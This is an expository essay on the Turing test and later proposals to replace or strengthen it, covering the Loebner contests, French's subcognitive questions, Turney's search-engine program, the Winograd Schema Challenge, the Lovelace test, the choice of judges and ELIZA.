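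Whalen lost to PC Therapist again. He blamed his refusal to use irrelevant remarks, which Weintraub's program produced constantly. Opening the conversation to any topic therefore made the programs easier to detect, but the same tactic still won. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decade's transcripts show that fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed every program.

Later entrants kept using characters to narrow the conversation. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the winners of 1997 and 1998. The first, CONVERSE, had strong opinions about Bill Clinton and about a lesbian couple he had welcomed to the White House the night before. The second played a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island who was using the internet to ask for rescue. Eugene Goostman later used a similar kind of character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The judge may ask such a program anything,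 but its character gives the judge a reason to excuse what it doesn't know.

Freedom also affected the human witnesses. At the 2001 contest, as the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported, a judge told one witness it was making mistakes and asked whether it felt all right. The witness, who was human, answered "I need oil". Another judge wondered whether the humans were imitating computers to confuse her. Turing had avoided this problem by giving the human player the job of helping the interrogator.

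Loebner also went beyond Turing's ban on demonstrations. After the prize committee "resigned en masse" (Loebner 2001), he required the winner of the top prize to deal with sound and pictures as well as text. Powers (1998), in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*, suggested a version of the school exercise "show and tell", in which each witness receives an object and talks about it. He thought this could test Harnad's claim that a program needs contact with the world to pass even the text test. If Harnad was right, the first program to pass in text should also manage the objects.

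The critic Mark Halpern thought that none of these changes could fix the contest. He had analysed the 1991 event at length in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis, and Loebner complained that Halpern had picked one of the worst examples. Halpern answered that he had read nearly all the later transcripts and found no reason to change his conclusions. He considered Turing's game invalid, so he thought the contests got worse, if anything, as they came closer to it. His reading of the transcripts is evidence that the programs had not improved much, but not that the game is invalid, since weak programs should fail a valid test.

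The open contest depended on the judges' questions, which were not always well chosen. By 2007 its organisers were screening entries with simple questions, such as whether a grape is larger than a grapefruit. Chip Vivant's programmer found that none of the well-known chatbots he tried online could say whether an orange is bigger than the moon. He gave up paid work for about five months to build a program that could, and entered it in 2008, but it did not reach the final. The people who talked to it mostly asked about its favourite sport or colour, and few asked about sizes.

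## Questions designed to expose a machine

An interrogator who asks whether an orange is bigger than the moon is looking for gaps in the machine's knowledge. She can also ask questions that could expose a machine for reasons that have little to do with ignorance. She can ask for a sum and see whether the answer comes too fast, ask a question that logic prevents a given computer from answering correctly, or ask about things that only someone with a body would have felt. Any of these might expose a machine that thinks perfectly well, so it is not obvious that a valid test should allow them.

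### Sums

Asked to add 34957 and 70764, Turing's witness answers 105621 after half a minute, which is too small by exactly 100. A computer of 1950 could do this sum in a small fraction of a second. A person might make the same mistake by forgetting a carry. The tens column comes to 12, and someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 16 instead of 17 in the hundreds column.

The error in the sum could be Turing's own or the printer's, but a dropped carry is the kind of deliberate mistake he wanted the machine to make. Its mistakes had to be "calculated to confuse the interrogator", so they could not be random. A witness who said that the sum came to 12 would look like a broken machine. Turing thought that a real mechanical fault would probably show itself through an unsuitable choice of mistake like this one.

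Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly types something false. A machine that learns from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion without any intention to deceive. Language models learn arithmetic largely from examples, and they can get long multiplications wrong when they have no calculator. An arithmetic mistake is therefore weaker evidence that the witness is human than it was in 1950.

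A machine must also pause as long as a person would, since people take longer over longer sums. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, lists the time people need to multiply large numbers among the quirks that could give a computer away. He also asks whether anyone really needs computers that add wrongly in order to seem human. Building such computers is a waste of engineering effort, but that does not make the test invalid. A machine needs some model of how people calculate to hide its skill well, and it fails the test if it hides that skill badly.

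A valid test can therefore allow sums, though an interrogator who relies on them will waste her time, because a programmer can easily add a delay and a few carrying errors. Hard questions are more useful when nobody has a reason to hide ability. When Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine language models play their game, in which one model imitates another, the models asked science and logic questions more often than human judges do in ordinary Turing tests. A weak answer could expose the imitator in that game, whereas a machine in Turing's game can give itself away by answering too well.

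### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing proved a similar result about computers, which he preferred to use here because it refers to machines directly. It concerns questions that a machine must answer with "Yes" or "No", and it holds even if the machine has unlimited storage and time.

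Turing gave only the form of the fatal question, which describes some machine and asks whether it will ever answer "Yes" to anything. The usual way to construct one is as follows. Call the computer under questioning M. Someone who knows exactly how M works designs a second machine, D. Whatever anyone asks D, it first works out how M would answer the question "Will D ever answer Yes?", and then does the opposite. (D has to contain a description of itself, which a standard programming technique makes possible.)

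The interrogator now asks M the same question. If M answers "Yes", D will answer "No" to everything, so M is wrong. If M answers "No", D will answer "Yes", so M is also wrong. If M never answers, D waits forever and never says "Yes", so the correct answer is "No", which M has not given.

Critics of the idea that machines can think used this result in an argument with four steps:

1. Every computer has a question of this kind, which it will answer wrongly or not at all.
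2. The human mind has no such limit, so a person can answer the question.
3. An interrogator who asks it can therefore tell the computer from the person.
4. So no computer can be sure of passing the test, and no computer is the equal of a mind.

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 developed the best-known later versions of the argument. Turing's short reply was that nobody had proved the second step. He did not think this settled the matter, because anyone who watches a machine give an answer that must be wrong genuinely feels superior to it. But he pointed out that people often give wrong answers themselves. They can also outdo only one machine at a time, and another machine may be able to answer the question that the first could not.

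The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds another gap in the second step. Even if the human mind were free of this particular limit, people might still be unable to answer some questions for other reasons.

The construction of D also shows how hard it is for a person to do better than M. Someone who watches M run without answering can't tell whether it will answer later. To be sure that the correct answer is "No", she has to know that M will never answer, and the natural reason for believing this is that M never makes mistakes. But a machine built for the imitation game is programmed to make mistakes, so the human witness can't be sure of the answer either.

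In practice an interrogator could hardly ask the question because, as the encyclopedia notes, she would need detailed knowledge of the computer's program, which the game doesn't give her. Typing out the 6.5 trillion binary digits of LLaMa-3.1-405B would take her more than 15,000 years at 40 words a minute, even with four digits packed into each character. The game also lets witnesses say more than "Yes" or "No". A machine could escape the trap by replying "I haven't the faintest idea", which is also what most people would say.

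The test does not need to forbid such questions, because they do not help the judge tell the human from the machine. If people turned out to have this special power, the test would be too strict, because a machine that thought well but lacked the power could fail.

### French's subcognitive questions

The cognitive scientist Robert French designed questions that most people can answer without effort. He introduced them at a conference in 1988 with *Subcognitive Probing* and made the full case in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, published in *Mind* in 1990. French accepted Turing's claim that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he denied that passing was a realistic aim for any machine that had not lived a human life.

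French calls a question subcognitive if its answer draws on associations that a person is not aware of having. He allowed the interrogator to put her questions to a sample of people before the test and record their average answers. During the test she puts the same questions to both witnesses, and the one whose answers are closer to the averages is almost certainly the human. French assumed that the interrogator, the sample and the human witness all come from the same culture.

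French began with how quickly people recognise words. They recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread" than just after seeing "dog" or a nonsense word. The interrogator measures these differences in a sample of people, then gives the witnesses the same task. To match the human pattern, a machine would need the right strength of association between all sorts of concepts. French's example is baking a cake, where the links between breaking the eggs, setting the oven and taking out the cake depend on the order in which people do these things.

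French expected critics to call this unfair, because reaction times seem to have nothing to do with intelligence. He therefore offered questions that look like ordinary conversation. The interrogator might ask witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as a name for a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal. French thought the name was awful because "flug" suggests "ugly" and "ugh", and "blogs" suggests "blob" and "bog". He thought "Flugly" was a good name for a child's teddy bear, since it suggests "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but a bad one for a glamorous film star. No dictionary contains these words, and a programmer could not list the answers in advance because anyone can invent more words.

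If critics also objected to invented words, the interrogator could use ordinary ones and ask for ratings of pens as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows or banana splits as medicine. French would give dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but most people from a place with autumn leaves think of it at once. Jokes, advertising slogans and lines of poetry could also work. French pointed out that Turing's interrogator asks about the wording of a Shakespeare sonnet.

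He concluded that nobody can remove subcognitive questions from the test without ruining it. Intelligence has something to do with sorting things into categories and seeing analogies, so a test of intelligence should ask about them, but the answers depend on associations that people build up by living.

### The seagull test

French illustrated the result with a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying up because smoke and balloons do, and having wings and feathers because penguins do. They fail to find a definition and settle on a test instead. They watch a seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. Helicopters and jet airliners fail, as do bats, beetles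 and hummingbirds. The philosophers have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and French argued that Turing's was likewise a test for thinking like a human being.

French added that intelligence comes in degrees, and that monkeys have more of it than sparrows and less than adult humans. The Turing test cannot detect such differences. He thought philosophers of AI might need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it.

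The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the charge of chauvinism because Turing never said that only a good conversationalist can be intelligent. This defends the test's logic, which French had accepted. He objected that nothing would pass. That objection depends on a prediction about which machines can pass, so experiments bear on it directly.

In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French extended the method to the body. The interrogator asks the witnesses to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers, and try to separate each other pair of fingertips in turn. The ring fingers will not separate. She might also ask whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold soup, a slap on the backside or a foot that has gone to sleep. Everyone French asked chose the foot.

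He admitted that many intelligent people would fail such a test, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities, but replied that the interrogator's only aim is to unmask the computer. This makes the test worse than his parable suggests, because the interrogator will sometimes reject a human witness in favour of a machine that has studied the local culture.

### Masking, guessing and the average person

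A machine could mask its reaction times by adding a random delay to each reply, but this works only if the human's timings are unclear too. Otherwise, the interrogator can identify the human as the witness who clearly responds faster to "butter" after "bread". Turing's 1950 paper already contained a better remedy, which was to let an intermediary pass the questions and answers between the rooms. Nobody could measure a difference of less than a tenth of a second through an intermediary, so the game can do without such timings. Leaving them out also fits Turing's reason for using text.

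The same reasoning applies to another of French's experiments from 2000, in which the witness puts his nose against a mark on the screen and the interrogator flashes letters into the blind spots of his eyes. This requires a computer screen, since a teleprinter prints on paper and cannot flash anything. French thought that replacing Turing's teleprinter with a screen was a very minor change.

Questions that ask for ratings are harder to exclude from the test. In *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years*, French argues that a machine might get away with guessing or lying once or twice, but that it would have to produce a convincing pattern over a long list of questions. He did not see how it could do that without having lived as people do.

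French's scoring method has a weakness because people disagree with one another. Suppose people's ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 2 points. The human witness's ratings will then have an average squared distance of 4 from the average ratings the interrogator uses. A machine that misses every average by exactly 1 point has an average squared distance of 1. An interrogator who follows French's rule takes the closer witness to be the human and so picks the machine, and asking more questions makes this mistake more likely. The interrogator could instead look for the witness whose distance from the average is typical of people, but a machine could imitate that too by varying its answers.

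A related kind of question exposes machines that can explain their own answers too well. French credits it to Donald Michie, who called the problem "superarticulacy". English speakers know how to pronounce the plurals of made-up words such as "platch", "snorp" and "brell", but few can explain why the three endings sound different. A machine that followed an explicit rule could explain it and so reveal that it was a machine. Its best defence is to hide the skill, as Turing recommended for arithmetic.

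### Turney's search engine

The most important reply was that a machine might learn human associations from what people write. Peter Turney, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, tried this in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) with a program that drew only on web pages. He agreed with French that the test was too strong, but thought French was wrong about what a computer without a body could do.

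His program, PMI-IR, measured how strongly a word *A* is associated with a word *B* by querying AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million pages. It counted the pages where the two words appear within ten words of each other and divided by the number of pages that contain *B*. Turney had built the program to find synonyms. On 80 questions from a test of English as a foreign language, it scored 74 per cent, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent.

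Turney rewrote French's questions as search queries himself and set the rules for converting the counts into ratings before he ran any search. He allowed himself one try per question. For the names and the musical instruments, the lowest figure in each group became 1 and the highest became 10. For smells, he compared how often a phrase appeared near "nice" and near "bad".

| Item | Pages found | Rating, 1 to 10 |
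|---|---|---|
| "Flugly" for a glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| "Flugly" for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| "Flugly" for a teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 of 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 of 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 of 1,880 | 10 |
| Smell of freshly baked bread | "nice" 8, "bad" 0, of 848 | 10 |
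| Smell of the ocean | "nice" 270, "bad" 107, of 45,360 | 7 |
| Smell of a wet bath towel | "nice" 0, "bad" 0, of 3 | 5 |

Several of the ratings rest on very little evidence, though their order looks human. AltaVista could not find enough examples of "Flugly", so Turney searched for any word that began with "Flu". The actress's rating came from a single page about a milk advertisement, where the matching word was "Fluid". The towel got the default rating of 5 because the search found neither "nice" nor "bad". Turney's only check on how people would answer was an informal survey, and he conceded that a proper one would be more persuasive. He argued that the results were enough to cast doubt on the claim that no computer could give humanlike ratings.

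### Lawyers, fathers and mothers

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, ran Turney's program on new questions. They had it rate lawyers as various animals, objects and insults, and gave the same list to 26 students at Willamette University. The students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, and least like telephones, kangaroos and birds. The program gave slimeballs its lowest rating, 1.06, and rated computers, cats and telephones highest.

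The names were a better test because they showed why the program failed. French and Labiouse had it rate ten common men's names and ten common women's names, each as the name of a father and as the name of a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and "John" was rated the best name for either parent. Names for Israeli and Palestinian ministers gave a correlation of 0.98. "Father" and "mother" tend to appear in the same passages, so a program that only counts neighbouring words can hardly tell them apart.

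This also explains why the program did well on synonyms. Writers use "mistake" or "slip" to avoid repeating "blunder", so words with similar meanings often appear close together. Hardly anyone writes about banana splits and medicine in the same sentence, but a person who remembers getting ice cream after having his tonsils out can rate banana splits as medicine.

These results are strong evidence against Turney's program but much weaker evidence against learning from text in general, because they come from one simple method that ignored word order and nearly all of the context. French and Labiouse argued that a better program would not help, because their interrogator knows the latest techniques and tries her questions on the program beforehand. She keeps only the questions it doesn't answer like a human, so it can pass only if none are left.

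An interrogator with that much preparation would be hard for anyone to satisfy. If she could study the human witness the same way, she would also find questions on which he differs from the average person. The argument shows that a determined investigator can tell a machine from a population of people, but this is a far higher standard than Turing's, which gave an average interrogator five minutes.

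### From co-occurrence to language models

French later became less sure that a machine could not acquire the associations. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, a short article in Science, French (2012) suggested that the vast amount of recorded data and better methods for analysing it might bring the test out of retirement. He mentioned a home where cameras and microphones had recorded about 85 per cent of a child's waking life up to the age of three. He also cited Watson, an IBM system with 2,880 processors and 15 terabytes of memory, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011.

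French wrote that someone had probably described the finger experiment on the internet, or would do so after reading his article, and that a program could find the description. He then asked whether it was so far-fetched that a machine with a full record of a person's experience might build a network of associations similar enough to that person's to pass the test.

By December of that year he had a different answer. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, he was convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because an interrogator could always ask about some obscure fact of human bodies or minds. He thought any attempt to separate fair questions from unfair ones would fail, and that researchers should therefore give up the test and build machines that admit to being machines. Such a machine might decline to discuss falling off a bicycle but talk well about romantic poetry,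 much as a priest can advise couples about marriage without having married.

Language models learn from text, as Turney's program did, but they learn to predict each word from the words before it, including their order, rather than just counting which words appear together. Sentences such as "his mother, Mary, was a nurse" give a model enough information to tell mothers' names from fathers'. People have also written that both fizzy drinks and sleeping feet tingle. The reasons French gave for Turney's failure therefore do not apply to these models, though he was right that counting neighbouring words was not enough.

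French's examples would now make a poor test of this. "Flugblogs", the ring fingers and the Coca-Cola have been in print for decades, with his explanations of the answers, so a language model may have learnt them from his papers. Turney could check that his smaller searches had not picked up French's articles, but it is much harder to know what influenced one answer from a model trained on a large part of the web. A fair experiment needs new questions, a proper sample of people, and human witnesses who answer under the same conditions as the machine. Questions about bodily quirks that nobody has described would be the hardest for a machine that learns only from text.

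A valid test of thinking does not have to ban questions about pens as weapons. The interrogator can compare the witness's rating with a table of average answers, which shows how typical the witness is of the people she polled. Or she can ask for a reason, as Turing's examiner does when the witness objects to a winter's day. A visitor from another culture, or French's imaginary person with eyes on his knees, might give an unusual rating and still explain that a pen is sharp enough to hurt someone but too short to be much use in a fight. French is right that nobody can draw a clear line around subcognitive questions, but it is much easier to forbid the interrogator to bring the table.

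## Fixed questions in place of conversation

Even if the table of average answers were forbidden, the interrogator could still ask anything and the witness could dodge the question. Around 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that free conversation was the weak point of the Turing test. He proposed replacing the conversation with multiple-choice questions that a machine cannot evade and anyone can mark.

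### The case against conversation

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern accepted most of Turing's argument. They agreed that intelligent behaviour is the right thing to test, and rejected Harnad's view that typed English is not enough to display it.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" objects to the Turing test's reliance on pretence. A machine asked "How tall are you?" must either evade the question or invent a body, and neither skill has much to do with thinking. The paper also argues that conversation is too forgiving. People accept jokes, puns and changes of subject as normal talk, which let chatbots in the Loebner contests avoid direct answers. An interrogator can respond only by asking more questions, and two people who read the same transcript may still disagree about the verdict.

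Levesque and his co-authors wanted questions on a wide range of subjects that ordinary English speakers find easy and that non-experts can mark. They considered captchas, the distorted numbers that websites use to keep programs out, which separated people from programs well at the time. But they could imagine a program that had learnt to read distorted digits from an enormous collection of examples, a skill too narrow to count as thinking.

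### The trophy and the suitcase

Each of Levesque's questions depends on what a pronoun refers to. One sentence reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the witness has to say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Almost everyone chooses the trophy. Changing only "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. A person gets both right by knowing that things don't fit when they are too large or the container is too small.

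Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used an example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen.

The pairs guard against shortcuts. *In defense of the Turing test* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2020) retells Levesque's example of an unpaired question, "Can a crocodile run a steeplechase?" People say no because they picture short legs and high hedges. A program could say no because it had found no record of a crocodile doing it, but the same method would give the wrong answer about gazelles.

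In the Winograd test, the examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" to both versions of the trophy question and be right about one. Over many questions it would score about 50 per cent, as would any method that ignores the changed word. Levesque and colleagues thought a person could answer 50 questions in about 25 minutes. Someone who guessed would get 45 or more right only about once in 475 million attempts.

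A good schema has to be so easy that a reader hardly notices the ambiguity. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he had won the competition," the winner is clearly Bill, but if "jealous" is changed to "pleased," it could be either man, so the pair fails. The changed word also must not give the answer away by itself. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is a bad question because pills cannot be pregnant.

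Schemas should also be "Google-proof", meaning that a simple count of words in a large body of text will not reveal the answer. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because it is going so fast, a program can match "fast" to "racecar" without understanding the sentence. The racecar was replaced with a delivery truck, which would have given Turney's word-counting program much less to go on.

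Like Turing, Levesque and colleagues made a modest claim about what a pass would prove. They said a machine that answered correctly would very probably be doing something that people would count as thinking in a person, but they left open whether it really thinks.

### The contest of 2016

Schemas were harder to write than their designers expected. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis wrote most of the first collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. Many promising sentences had no workable partner. The public collection eventually reached 150 schemas.

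This shortage affected the only contest held, at an AI conference in New York in July 2016. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 to a program that scored at least 90 per cent in each of two rounds and came within five points of human performance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz explain in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the first round asked what 60 pronouns referred to. Most of the pronouns came from published books, because these were easier to collect than schemas. One was the "it" in a passage where a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". Only the second round would use schemas.

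Four teams entered six programs in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, which scored between 32 and 48 per cent. The best score rose to 58 per cent after the organisers corrected some punctuation in the input files. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that random answers would have scored 44 per cent. No program qualified for the second round, so the organisers never ran it. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, the organisers report that 21 volunteers gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time.

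Kocijan and colleagues add that most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples. On new examples, these programs did no better than chance. Ortiz did not expect anyone to pass at the next contest, which was planned for 2018 but never took place.

### How language models beat the challenge

Researchers went on testing programs on a standard set of 273 sentences from the public collection. Kocijan and colleagues give these scores:

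| Year | System | Practice on similar sentences | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and looked-up knowledge | no | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small, purpose-built language models | no | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | no | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | no | 88.3% |

People who answered 143 of the schemas scored about 92 per cent, so RoBERTa came close to human performance about three years after the contest. It had been trained further on sentences from a collection of about 44,000, which paid online workers had written in the style of Winograd schemas.

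GPT-3 did nearly as well without this practice. OpenAI built it to much the same design as GPT-2 but about a hundred times larger, and it scored almost 18 points higher. A model that size takes far more computation to train, so growing computing power explains a good part of the challenge's defeat.

### Why the scores did not settle the question

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, were among those who declared it beaten in 2022. They concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

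Researchers found that simple word patterns could solve 37 of the 273 questions. In one, a falling tree crashes through a roof and something has to be "repaired", which people say of roofs far more often than of trees. A program that solved these 37 and guessed the rest would average about 57 per cent. The flawed questions could therefore explain the first score in the table, but not scores near 90.

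Other researchers argued that the models' scores were inflated by lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and training text that gave away knowledge the test was supposed to measure. When they corrected for these problems, the scores fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues note that this analysis covered only models trained on the task, so it does not apply to models like GPT-3.

The designers' most important mistake was assuming that, because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do so too. A model can learn enough patterns from text to solve the trophy sentence without being able to use the same facts to pack a suitcase or follow a story about packing one. At the time, models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the correct explanation for it.

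The schemas also covered only part of common sense. Just one required reasoning about what people know of other people's beliefs, and hardly any involved crafts or farming.

Before any program came close to passing the test, others had predicted that one could pass without understanding, which weakens the suspicion that the designers downgraded the test because a machine had passed it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Two months later, the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system in the table.

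The evidence about explanations is now old, and current language models can explain in their own words why the trophy is too big. This explanation proves little, though, because hundreds of articles have cited the trophy sentence and many explain it. Whether the models have common sense depends on how they handle new situations, which scores on the original schemas can no longer show.

### Tests of expertise and invention

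Other researchers proposed replacing the imitation game with harder tasks, or with several tasks at once. In January 2015 about 50 of them met in Austin, Texas, and favoured a competition with several events, including the Winograd challenge. According to Scientific American, they reasoned that no single test measures intelligence, just as no single test measures athletic ability.

In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed that a machine should try to pass for an expert in a field such as chemistry, with another expert as the judge. Small talk or a made-up childhood would not help it pass. The test keeps the live judge but narrows the subject, so a machine could be an excellent chemist and know nothing about everyday objects such as suitcases. The test is therefore open to Gunderson's complaint about the vacuum cleaner. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, later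 argued that steady growth in computing power would inevitably produce machines that could pass for experts.

The Lovelace test takes its name from Ada Lovelace, whose doubts about Babbage's machine Turing had answered in 1950. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that attempts to pass Turing's game had turned into efforts to trick people. They wanted to test instead whether a machine can originate something. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

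1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, so it is not the result of a hardware fault.
3. The machine's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the third condition does not specify how detailed the explanation has to be. If it must be complete, many dull programs pass, because nobody can trace every step by which a long program arrived at 3.16 instead of 3.17. If a rough explanation is enough, every machine fails, because the designer can say that it took in some input, processed it and produced a story, though that is also a fair description of a human novelist.

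Language models make this objection more pressing. Their developers know the full design and training method, yet cannot explain in detail why a model wrote one sentence instead of another. Under a strict reading of the third condition, a model could therefore pass by writing a shopping list. The test also counts the designer's ignorance in the machine's favour. Turing would have liked to admit machines that their builders could not explain, but he still expected them to win the game.

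The AI researcher Mark Riedl thought the original Lovelace test lacked clear, measurable criteria. R&D World reported that in his version, Lovelace 2.0, the evaluator sets defined constraints and does not have to judge whether the result is surprising. This makes the test easier to apply, but it no longer checks whether the designer can explain the output.

### Clean scores or live questions

Neufeld and Finnestad defend open conversation against Levesque. They argue that Turing allowed a machine to hide that it is a machine, which is different from hiding that it is not intelligent. An interrogator who suspects that it is not intelligent can press for an answer or ask a few Winograd schemas.

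The interrogator can also ask questions that have no agreed answer. Suppose she says that Mike cut an opening in a wall for a new window, "but it was too big". "It" could mean the opening or the window, so the designers of a schema would have to reject the sentence. In a conversation, a good witness would ask which one she meant. Neufeld and Finnestad conclude that schemas test the understanding a machine already has, while conversation tests whether it can reach an understanding with someone else.

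A machine's answers to fixed questions get the same score whoever marks them, so researchers can compare one machine with another and this year's results with last year's. However, developers can train machines on similar questions, and the questions themselves may end up in the training text. Keeping the questions secret prevents a machine from memorising the answers, but the machine can still learn how to answer questions of that type, as RoBERTa did with its thousands of practice sentences.

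Models have also improved quickly on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a fixed set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The best score by a model was 8 per cent when Long Phan and colleagues published the test in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. Some of the gain may come from the tools, but most people would score far lower on the same exam.

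In 2013, Ortiz and others suggested asking for explanations, which would make a fixed test harder to beat by practice. The designers of the Winograd challenge decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise warns that free-form explanations would make the marking more ambiguous. Kocijan and colleagues suggest giving up the clear-cut score if necessary, and mention questioning a system interactively to see how deep its understanding goes, which is close to the viva that Turing described. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who have run controlled Turing tests on language models, also defend live testing because the questioner can adapt.

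The quality of a live test depends on the person who runs it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once asked the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which plays a 13-year-old boy, how many legs a camel has. It replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" That answer would be wrong on a multiple-choice test, but a judge in a live test has to decide whether a teenager might be joking.

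## The people in the game: who judges and who is imitated

The result of a Turing test depends on who asks the questions and whom the machine has to imitate. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, suggested that a camel has three legs. Some judges would put this down to teenage humour, and others would take it as proof that they were talking to a machine. A program might also pass for a 13-year-old boy but not for a vet. Turing chose his judges with some care, but he left it unclear whom the machine should imitate, and scholars have argued about it ever since.

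### Judges who know too much

Turing's 1950 forecast was about an "average interrogator", and in the 1952 broadcast he required that the jurors not be experts on machines. His 1948 report suggests why. People have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something, he wrote, if they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. In 1950 he similarly described intelligent behaviour as a slight departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of a computation, but not one that leads to random behaviour or pointless loops.

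A machine can be unpredictable without being clever. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict the next reply from the earlier ones, yet anyone who had read the program could work out every reply. An expert judging a conversation program might likewise see the rule behind an answer that an ordinary juror found witty.

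Gonçalves argues that Turing kept experts from judging because he expected them to explain away any intelligence a machine showed. This tendency is now known as the AI effect. People assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, then decide that the task never required it.

Turing described this reaction in 1950, before it had a name. He wrote that when someone claims a machine could do something and explains how, listeners are unimpressed because they think any mechanical method is "really rather base". He also compared the mind to an onion. When people can explain one of its operations mechanically, they decide it was only a skin covering the real mind, strip it off, and find another skin. Turing asked whether they would ever reach the real mind, or only a last skin with nothing in it.

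The AI effect is sometimes justified. Programs that played chess well and could do nothing else showed that chess skill does not require wider ability, so people were right to stop counting it as a sign of one. A change of mind is harder to defend when the critic has learnt only that a machine can now do the task. An ordinary juror in Turing's game is less likely to make this mistake, because she sees the answers but not the method.

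Gonçalves gives another reason for using ordinary judges. Turing had also forecast a change in how people talk about machines, and experts might be too close to the machines to notice it. This reason fits the average interrogator in Turing's forecast better than his 1952 rule, which excluded only experts on machines. Under that rule, a barrister or a school examiner could sit on the jury, and either would probably ask better questions than the average person.

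### ELIZA

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that ordinary people could err in the opposite direction. His program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, replied to whatever people typed. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions.

ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had patterns attached, and each pattern had ready-made replies with gaps in them. One pattern matched any sentence that contained "you", then other words, then "me". If a person typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA put the words between "you" and "me", here just "hate", into the gap in a reply and produced "What makes you think I hate you". The program had no information about hatred, so if the person had typed "purple" instead, the reply would have been "What makes you think I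 purple you".

When ELIZA found no keyword, it typed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or went back to something the person had said earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant of the world without seeming strange. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Judges could later similarly attribute PARRY's poor answers to paranoia and Eugene Goostman's to his age.

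Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA for an IBM 7094, whose main memory was about 1/850 the size Turing thought the imitation game would need, but some people still treated the program as a real therapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. She knew that ELIZA was a program, so knowing this is not enough to keep people from treating a program as a person. In Turing's terms, she knew that it followed rules but had not worked them out.

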